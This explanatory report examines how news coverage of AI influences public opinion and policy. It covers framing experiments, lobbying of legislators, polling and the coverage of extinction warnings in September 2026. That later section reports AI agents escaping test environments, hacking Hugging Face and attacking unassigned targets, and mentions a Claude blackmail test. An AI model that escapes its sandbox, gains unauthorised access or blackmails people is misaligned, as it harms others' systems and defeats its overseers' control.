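Mistakes in AI coverage do the most harm when lawmakers act on them. Coverage can influence lawmakers indirectly, by changing what voters want, or directly, when a lawmaker or aide reads a story and acts on it regardless of what voters think.

To show that coverage affects policy through public opinion, researchers need evidence that it changes opinion, that the change outlasts the survey, and that lawmakers respond to it. To show that coverage affects lawmakers directly, they need evidence that lawmakers saw it and did something they would not have done otherwise. Most research on attitudes to AI can't show either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys. Only 12.4% used survey experiments, and 3.2% analysed news.

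### Experiments with framed texts

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different accounts of AI and then ask everyone the same questions. Because people don't choose which account they read, a difference in answers too large to be luck must come from the text.

In the experiment closest to real news, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and gave some of them a mock newspaper article of about 400 words on AI's possible benefits for health, jobs, safety and education. Others got a mock article on the dangers in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI.

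*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, or no statement, and then said whether politicians should intervene. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) used short texts about how AI benefits or harms the environment, each attributed to either a scientist or a journalist.

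| What people read | Sample | Effect of the negative text on support for government action | Effect of the positive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news article | 3,165 people in the US | +0.21 on a scale of 1 to 7 | No clear effect |
| Fictitious political statement | 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy | +6.7 percentage points | −2.6 percentage points |
| Text on AI and the environment | 2,142 people in the US | +5.4 on a scale of −100 to 100 | −4.2, not statistically significant |

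Negative texts thus made people somewhat more supportive of government action. The effects in the first and third rows are each about 3% of the scale. Beliefs changed much more. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative text lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, more than five times as much as it raised their support for regulation. People can accept a news story's account of a problem without much change in the laws they want.

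The figures in the first row may be slightly off. The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 877 in the negative group and 829 in the positive group. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, a kind of difference that random assignment is meant to prevent.

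The statistical significance of the result in the third row also depends on the choice of test. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of each effect, and this gave a p-value of 0.027 for the negative text. The more common two-sided test would double that to about 0.054, just over the usual limit of 0.05. Their abstract also lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, although the combined effect was not significant. A reporter who read only the abstract would report this as a finding.

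People gave a claim about as much weight when they believed a reporter had passed it on as when they believed it came directly from a scientist, so an error added by a reporter may well influence them as much as the original finding.

Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which described both the good and the bad that AI might do, raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points. Even-handed articles may therefore also change readers' views.

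The term "intervention" is also vague. When participants chose specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Even people who want action may do little about it. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a Change.org petition about AI, but only about 3% did.

All these results come from people who had just finished reading. Effects on opinion can last several days, though a bill usually takes much longer to move through a legislature. In an experiment in early 2023, more than 1,500 American workers rated expert comments as part of a paid job. Those who had read comments about AI still differed in their views on government use of algorithms four to seven days later, in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer.

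### Which came first, the news or the opinion?

If a poll finds that people who read a lot of gloomy AI news are also gloomy about AI, the news may have made them gloomy. But worried people may also seek out worrying stories, and editors may print more of what readers click on. Or layoffs at a local employer may have caused both the stories and the worry.

Allaham and colleagues found that American news outlets on the left and right stress different AI risks. People choose outlets partly for their politics, so differences between the readers of two newspapers may have existed before either newspaper wrote about AI.

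*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, surveyed the same people in the US over time and found that their use of technology news predicted how their support for AI later changed. This is better evidence than a single poll that news use affects opinion, because a later opinion can't cause earlier reading. The study can't rule out that people who follow technology news differ in some other way that explains the change, such as having jobs where AI arrives early.

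News may also inform people without changing what policies they want. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules. This did not lead directly to support for legal requirements, which depended more on whether people thought the existing rules went far enough.

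The tone of coverage does not easily explain a recent change in US opinion. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points, to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. If coverage had simply become more negative, both groups should have lost confidence, unless they were reading very different news. Many people were probably responding to the change of party instead.

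### Using a chatbot as a rival to reading about one

Many people now form their impressions of AI by using chatbots as well as by following the news. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested how using ChatGPT affects people's opinions of AI. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used it. Everyone did three short office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

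Those told to use it were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. This effect was about as large as that of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, in the opposite direction, though the questions and samples differed. But the same people became more supportive of government-funded training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to gain from AI and wanted help for workers who would not.

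Other evidence suggests that using AI has only a narrow effect on people's attitudes. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, describes an April 2023 experiment in which some of 220 people had a short conversation with a chatbot. The conversation affected their feelings about that kind of system but not about AI in general. In the experiment with paid workers, either an algorithm or a human manager assigned them to their task. Those assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but the experience didn't change their views on government use of algorithms, although reading about AI did.

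Earlier surveys mostly linked experience with approval. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes research in which people who knew more about AI were more willing to support driverless cars and robotic surgery, but not autonomous weapons. This link may arise because people who already like a technology are more likely to try it. Young Americans use chatbots the most but are pessimistic about AI, which also suggests that widespread use will not necessarily make voters relaxed about it.

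### Emails to every state legislator

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports the results of the best-known experiment on influencing lawmakers directly. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists now at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators.

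Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the US and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar on AI in December 2021.

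Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), an article for general readers, gave the figure for stories as 30%. The ethical and economic versions did equally well.

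These are relative increases. If 10% of offices responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the share to 13.4%, not 44%.

A click also doesn't show how a legislator will vote. An aide may have clicked instead of the legislator, and better-staffed legislatures did engage more. A legislator may also open a fact sheet out of curiosity, or to find something to argue against. Schiff and Schiff wrote that stories can be "just as persuasive as expert information", but they had measured attention. They did not ask legislators whether they had changed their minds or track how they later voted.

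The emails were not news stories, and the experiment did not test whether legislators notice when a story leaves out an important condition. There is some reason to worry that they don't, because legislators in states with no AI laws were more likely to engage, and they may have had the least knowledge to check a story against.

A better test would send legislators real news coverage. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, by Senninger and Seeberg, describes a field experiment on whether public concern, rival parties' priorities, news stories and statistics might catch a politician's attention. Researchers could adapt it to AI by sending legislators two accurate articles about the same AI test, one giving the test's conditions in the first paragraph and the other in the last, and then comparing the questions the legislators asked in committee.

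### Does Congress follow the newspapers?

Researchers can also compare the timing of news coverage with what politicians say. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, did this for 2017 to 2019, using 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 4.9 million tweets by the public with the hashtag #AI. For each pair of groups, he estimated how much one group's output rose in weeks when the other's was unusually high (by one standard deviation):

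| More AI messages from | Change in the same week | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Congress +22.4% | Yes |
| The New York Times | Congress +13.1% | Yes |
| Congress | The New York Times +8.5% | Yes |
| Congress | The public +2.4% | Yes |
| The public | The New York Times +0.9% | No |
| The New York Times | The public −0.1% | No |

The 13.1% increase amounts to less than one extra tweet a week from all of Congress. Both increases happened in the same week, so they don't show who followed whom. A company's announcement on Monday could prompt both an article on Tuesday and a tweet on Wednesday. When Schiff put all three groups into one model and looked at the weeks that followed, the public's tweets still predicted those of Congress, but the estimate for the Times was compatible with no effect.

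The last row is evidence against the indirect route, because people did not tweet more about AI in weeks when the Times wrote more about it. But people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical of the public. Many probably work in technology and would have heard the news before the Times printed it.

No similar study seems to cover the years since ChatGPT, or to use bills and hearings instead of tweets. *How new issues become polarized* examines legislative debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, along with a survey of 129 state legislators, but it is about how parties come to disagree. Transcripts of such debates would be a good source for a study of the press. Errors in them would be especially useful, because many people could arrive at a correct figure independently, but a legislator who says that generating an email uses 519 mL of water almost certainly got the number, directly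 or through others, from the Washington Post's story.

### A senator on ChatGPT and chemistry

In March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrongly claimed on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, and warned that "we aren't ready" for what was coming. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence of it was incorrect. Several other researchers also objected.

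Murphy's claims were not all equally bad:

| Murphy's claim | Was it right? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT could do advanced chemistry | Exaggerated at the time. It knew a lot of chemistry but made frequent mistakes |
| Nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry | Mostly right. Nobody wrote chemical rules into it, but its developers trained it on text that included chemistry |
| It decided to teach itself | Wrong. Developers ran the training, and the model made no such decision |
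| It then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked | Wrong. OpenAI released it |

Mitchell slightly overstated her criticism, because language models do acquire abilities that nobody programs into them individually. This is one of the stranger facts about the technology, and a senator has good reason to care about it. Murphy told his critics that he had been using shorthand.

The shorthand mattered because it left out the company. A law can regulate how a company chooses the training text, tests the result and releases it, but a legislature has little to regulate if a program decides by itself to learn chemistry and share it.

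Murphy's post gave no source, so it isn't clear that he got the idea from the press. Earlier that month, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, had given a talk in which they said language models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry. The wording is similar enough to make the talk a plausible source, but not to prove that it was. No bill seems to have depended on the claim.

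### Water in disputes over data centres

Claims about water are more likely to affect a decision, because local governments vote on individual data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them. Opponents may be as concerned about noise, electricity bills or AI itself as about water.

Some local worries about water are well founded. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously declined to annex land for Project Blue, a large data centre development, after residents objected to how much water and electricity it would use. Tucson is in a desert and relies heavily on the shrinking Colorado River, so its council can reasonably ask whether a new industrial customer is worth the water, however little each chatbot answer uses. The developer later proposed a cooling system that needs far less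 water, but such systems generally use more electricity, which may shift part of the burden elsewhere.

Even by Hao's corrected figure, Google's data centre in Cerrillos could have used more water than all the town's residents combined. Anyone who heard only that the original figure was wrong might conclude that the town had nothing to worry about.

The bottle-of-water figure, by contrast, is no use to a council, even apart from the error in its energy estimate. Most of that water would evaporate at power plants, which may be in another county or state. A council also can't work out how much water a building will need from a per-answer figure without knowing how many answers the building will produce. Google's much lower figure has the same limitation, so a company can't use it to show that a particular site will be harmless.

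A council deciding on a data center needs to know the most water the site could take on a hot day in a dry month, and how much the local system can spare at that time. An annual average can hide a shortage in July. The council also needs to know whether the site would use drinking water or treated wastewater, and how much would evaporate instead of returning to the system.

A weak claim about water use became government advice in Britain in August 2025. During a drought, the government published a list of ways to save water at home, which included deleting old emails and pictures because data centres need water for cooling. A stored email sits on equipment that runs anyway, so deleting it saves almost nothing. The same list advised people to fix leaking toilets, which can waste 200 litres or more a day. The advice on deleting files wasn't about AI, and its origin is unclear, but it relied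 on the same false impression that small digital acts use noticeable amounts of water.

### Laws that define AI

A lawmaker who thinks AI means chatbots may write rules that suit only chatbots. For example, a state law requiring every AI system to tell users that they are talking to a machine would make sense for a customer service chatbot. It would not help someone denied a loan by a scoring program, because that person never talked to the program. They would need a reason for the decision and a way to challenge it.

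Accurate coverage of AI can affect politics. In the Netherlands, an algorithm that looked for fraud in child benefit claims contributed to false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Allaham and colleagues cite this as a case that investigative journalists helped to expose.

The European Union's AI Act prompted a long dispute about what counts as AI. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, covered software made with any of a list of techniques, including machine learning, hand-written logic and statistical methods. Critics in industry and some national governments objected that this definition would cover a lot of ordinary software. Civil society groups wanted to keep it broad, because a simple program can wrongly refuse someone a benefit just as a complicated one can.

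A very broad definition of AI might make a shop check whether its sales spreadsheet counts, while a narrow one could let a company escape the rules by using an older method that does the same damage. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses a definition close to the OECD's but leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The definition still needed explaining after the law passed, and the European Commission published guidelines on it in February 2025.

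The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act mainly addressed systems built for one purpose, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. EU legislators added some after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The publicity around chatbots probably improved the law in this respect by drawing attention to a real gap. The law also kept its stricter requirements for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and it exempted the detection of financial fraud from the credit-scoring category. A law written only in response to headlines about chatbots could easily have omitted these provisions.

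A US definition from 2020 has a similar gap. It refers to systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which clearly includes a fraud detector. It includes a chatbot that writes a poem only if each word counts as a prediction. That reading is technically defensible, but most readers would not understand the phrase that way. The OECD's current definition avoids the problem by listing "content" among the outputs.

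Voters may blur these categories too. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a positive text about AI that saves energy in buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people lump both together as "AI". This is one result among many, and the text did not change how much people planned to use AI overall. But if that explanation is right, a story about one kind of AI could change support for rules on another.

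### Who supplies the news

Politicians and companies also influence the press. Schiff's figures are consistent with this, since the New York Times published more about AI in weeks when members of Congress tweeted more about it. Politicians make news by holding hearings and proposing bills, and companies supply many of the stories and sources, as Brennen and colleagues found in Britain. When a newspaper reports a company's warning and a senator then quotes the newspaper, the company's message has reached the senator through what looks like an independent source.

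*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how the FrameWorks Institute, which advises advocates on communication, developed ways of talking about AI. Its staff interviewed people, ran group discussions and tested the results in survey experiments, with 8,255 participants in all. Academics use much the same methods to find out whether framing works, but the institute wants to know which frame works best, so that advocates can use it with reporters and the public.

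Campaigns can use news stories as material. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends that campaigns for safety rules start with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. They should then describe an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and end with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would react, but campaigns can still use them to choose their messages. A lawmaker who hears about the OpenAI incident may therefore be hearing a version that a consultant chose because test groups responded to it.

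## Coverage of extinction risk in September 2026

The OpenAI incident in Engagious's test messages was one of two that became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

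Calls for slower AI development also began before September. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which draws on AFP and Reuters reports, Anthropic called for a slowdown in early June, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release.

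### From a resignation to the White House

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct.

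Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, said Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X's public counter shows views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably lower. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted that they agreed. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen".

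By Monday, September 14, AI was the top story on the American networks' evening news. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) said that ABC and NBC had echoed "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse", while CBS had let viewers decide for themselves.

On September 29, three weeks after Coxon's posts, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a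 start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord's name is a new source of confusion about what "superintelligence" means. The word usually refers to AI that exceeds human intelligence, and Coxon used it in that sense. But on the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Official usage now applies the term to America.gov, a chatbot that helps people navigate government services. A reader could easily think that the accord deals only with hypothetical future machines, or that superhuman AI already handles passport applications.

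### Did journalists just repeat what the companies said?

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology and media writer Karl Bode (2026) called the extinction warning a "completely unsubstantiated claim" that advertising-dependent media had spread for clicks. The media critic Jeff Jarvis complained that news organisations "lap up" AI leaders' claims of superhuman power and treat company heads as intellectuals. Downes (2026) quoted this in *They’re Covering the Wrong AI Story* and judged Jarvis's article overstated and crude but "not wrong". In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, published by the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, Prévost (2026) argued that journalism had failed and that the media panic delighted the industry.

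The critics are right that a chief executive's forecast isn't a finding. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Reporters should present that as a worry about the future from somebody who sells AI agents. Bode also mentions an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%. Reporters should present that number as one person's judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate such a rate.

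But the charge doesn't fit all of the coverage. The AP story about Coxon reported that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products look all-powerful, and it included his denial that his post was a "marketing stunt". When Trump said that the government's new AI tool could not "in theory, be hacked into", Reuters added that he had offered no evidence. Bode illustrated his argument with screenshots of headlines, which show that alarming headlines existed but not how common they were. A content analysis of that month's coverage could settle this, but nobody seems to have published one.

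Many of the warnings also came from people not speaking for a company. Coxon was leaving the industry. Hubinger publicly agreed with an attack on his own employer, and over 1,000 staff had signed the July petition. Outside the companies, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improved. A story about AI risk that left out all of these people to avoid repeating industry claims would have omitted important facts.

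These sources are less independent of each other than their number suggests. Employees of AI companies read the same papers, know the same people and often own shares in their employers, so a thousand signatures from them are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments. The companies also produced most of the published tests, including the Claude blackmail test of 2025. On the other hand, a company gains little by announcing that its model has broken into another firm's systems. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, and that report is hard to explain as marketing.

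The incidents also support only part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. That argument depends on AI systems becoming far more capable, continuing to act against their developers' wishes, and doing so in a way that people can't stop in time. The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence that models sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. It is much weaker evidence that people would lose control of a stronger system, since OpenAI discovered the break-in and paused some of its tests.

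### Checking the claims about AI

Both the people who gave the warnings and the people who mocked them made claims about what AI can do, or about what others had said it could do. By December 2026 several of these could be checked:

| Claim | Who made it | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Coxon | Unproven. Models had broken into some real systems, which is a long way from all of them |
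| They will soon "revolutionize any field overnight" | Coxon | Partly borne out in mathematics, though over months. Not borne out in ordinary office work |
| A swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Amodei | Can't be judged until September 2027 |
| The hacking software did what its makers had programmed it to do | Bode | Wrong, by Amodei's account. The agents attacked targets that nobody had given them |
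| Coxon believes software could soon gain "full human-level awareness" | Bode | Not in the passages that AP and AFP quoted, which are about what AI could do |
| Most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong | Philip Ball | Needs a count. Some well-known sceptical predictions have failed too |
| The feared events "won't happen" | Trump | Nobody can know this, and unauthorised hacking had already happened |

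Bode's mistake about awareness affects his whole argument. He says there is no evidence that software is about to become aware and kill people, and he treats this as a refutation of Coxon. But Coxon warned about systems that can hack, do research and acquire resources, and that warning could be right or wrong whether or not those systems have experiences. A program doesn't need to be aware to break into a computer, for example. Bode also accepts that automated hacking has reached a frightening new speed and scale, which is a good part of what worried Coxon.

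Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Industry work does give people a financial interest, and perhaps an exaggerated idea of their work's importance, but it also gives them access to models and internal test results that outsiders haven't seen. Outsiders have also made failed predictions. In 2024, Forrester's experts told executives that generative AI was no good at complex mathematics, and two years later it was proving famous theorems.

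Coxon's phrase "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" is harder to judge, because people can race toward superintelligence even if nobody is close to building it. METR later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but judged the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These findings are evidence against both the idea that AI was already improving itself without people and Bode's picture of overpaid young men "spooked by their own card tricks".

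Fortune's headline overstated Coxon's time at Anthropic. It said he had quit over what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but the AP story beneath it explained that the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bode wrote that Coxon had been at Anthropic for "all of four months", which fits AFP's report that he had joined the company only that year. But that figure leaves out his time at OpenAI, which makes him look like a beginner.

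Amodei's language deserves the same scrutiny as the headlines. He called the agents in the Hugging Face incident "a fanatically devoted collective". The important fact is that many agents acted together to attack systems unrelated to their task. "Fanatically devoted" adds a motive that nobody has observed, as "a mind of its own" did in the story of the drone.

Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". The complaint is fair for questions that have answers, such as what the models did at Hugging Face and whether anyone had told them to. But no newspaper could have answered the biggest question, whether AI will kill everyone, because experts disagree. An article that seemed to settle it either way would have been less accurate, even if readers found it more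 comforting.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Lennard (2026) made the best-known version of this argument that month in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on the news site The Intercept. She argued that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, though she didn't claim to know whether the executives believed their own warnings. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

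If people have a limited supply of worry, a story about extinction should make them less concerned about problems such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the journal PNAS.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with about 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then measured how concerned people were about catastrophe and about immediate harms. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select the best-looking result afterwards.

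Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which had worried them much more than extinction to begin with. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about immediate harms, such as an algorithm rejecting their job application.

These participants, like those in other framing experiments, answered questions soon after reading, while Americans who followed the news in September 2026 saw the subject day after day, with famous executives endorsing the warnings. Still, the polls from that month agree with the experiments. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out the day after the accord, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing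 harm. If the coverage had stopped people from worrying about other AI risks, the second figure should have been larger.

The experiments also don't address the more plausible half of Lennard's argument. Readers can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but an evening newscast has a fixed length. If an editor gives the top slot to extinction, another story loses it, though that story may or may not be about a data centre. Lawmakers' time is also limited, so a committee that spends its two hours on rogue agents can't spend them on hiring software.

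Measuring this would mean counting the minutes or articles the same outlets gave to present harms before, during and after September, and doing the same for committee hearings. A burst of interest in AI might take space from other AI stories, or it might take space from sport or celebrity news and leave AI's present harms with more coverage than before. Data centres, at least, still got attention on the day of the accord. Rugaber and colleagues reported that local opposition to them had come up at the White House, and reporters asked Trump whether his support for them would lose Republicans votes.

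### Who gains from the warnings

Another complaint was that the warnings help AI companies raise money. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, wrote that apocalyptic ideas serve the AI sector's "hunger for investment capital". The logic is that a technology powerful enough to end the world must also be able to earn a fortune. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale did include both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

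The warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of salesmanship, however, because companies list risks there partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding any. Lennard, who suggested the warnings might be hype to attract investors, acknowledged that AI shares had fallen during the September coverage. OpenAI said it would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Fear may help AI companies raise money in the long run, but it did not obviously do so that month.

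Bonilla's objection concerned regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A large company may welcome an expensive safety requirement because smaller rivals can't afford it. Bonilla wrote that the media appeared to have "launched a campaign" for regulatory capture. His evidence was that ABC and NBC had covered the day's top story similarly. But news programmes often do that without any campaign, and CBS covered the story differently.

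Bode, who has very different politics, also expected the warnings to lead to laws that protect big AI companies. Neither prediction had come true by the end of September. The accord is voluntary and puts no obligation on smaller companies. But it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and an outside auditor would cost a start-up a much larger share of its budget than it would cost Google. A fair test of the capture theory would be whether the requirements of any law that follows depend on how dangerous a model is or only on whether a company can pay for the paperwork.

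The critics' theories also partly contradict each other. Lennard feared that the warnings would keep the government from acting on AI's present harms, while Bonilla feared that they would lead to regulation. Both theories can describe the main effect only if the government regulates distant dangers and ignores current ones.

### Did the coverage change public opinion?

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% told Pew Research Center that it was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said in late September that AI in the United States was developing too quickly. That poll was conducted by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

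The questions were not identical, and AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so these figures could hide a real rise of about four points, but not one of 15. The share who thought AI was developing too slowly was 2% in February and 8% in September. The difference may come from the answer options rather than a small movement away from alarm. In the AP-NORC results reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the three answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone was left undecided.

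AP-NORC interviewed people from September 24 to 28 and published the results on October 8. The poll therefore measured opinion after most of the extinction coverage but before the accord.

Quinnipiac provides a better comparison because it asked the same question twice. In its September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. Yet YouGov's article about a poll of September 18 to 21 was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two results are compatible because people may become more worried about AI's risks to the world without expecting it to make their own daily lives any worse, as one would expect from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

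Longer trends also make it hard to attribute increased concern to September's news. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity, and the figures have since become 61% and 44%. The increase among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years.

Different questions about slowing down AI gave very different results within the same few weeks:

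| What the pollster asked | Result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? (AP-NORC) | 64% too quickly | September 24–28 |
| Would it be good to slow AI development? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 55% yes | September 17–20 |
| Which of four options should AI companies follow? (Quinnipiac) | 47% slow down, 30% stop until their safety can be evaluated | Published September 30 |

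Depending on the poll, a journalist could write that just over half of Americans want to slow AI down or that more than three quarters want to slow or stop it. Neither figure would show a change in opinion. Someone who compared the Reuters/Ipsos figure with Pew's 63% from February could also wrongly conclude that alarming news had made people less concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

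Two of these polls also produced the same number for different fears, so a reporter who remembers only "73% are worried about AI" could confuse them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

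### Did it lead to the White House accord?

Widespread coverage of Coxon's resignation may have helped bring about the companies' White House meeting three weeks later. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the meeting aimed to address "Americans' fears about the technology", which suggests that public opinion mattered to the president. But most Americans already had those fears in February, well before Coxon's posts, so the fears can't all have come from September's coverage.

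The administration had other reasons to act. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". A Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions the hacking incidents and the backlash against data centres, which was a problem for Republicans before the elections on November 3. The government had also agreed with China the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Any of these might have led to a meeting even without news coverage of extinction risk.

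The companies could also influence the accord without going through the press. Amodei's essay had called for independent auditors, and the accord includes them. Amodei signed the accord, so the idea could have reached the White House directly from him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures.

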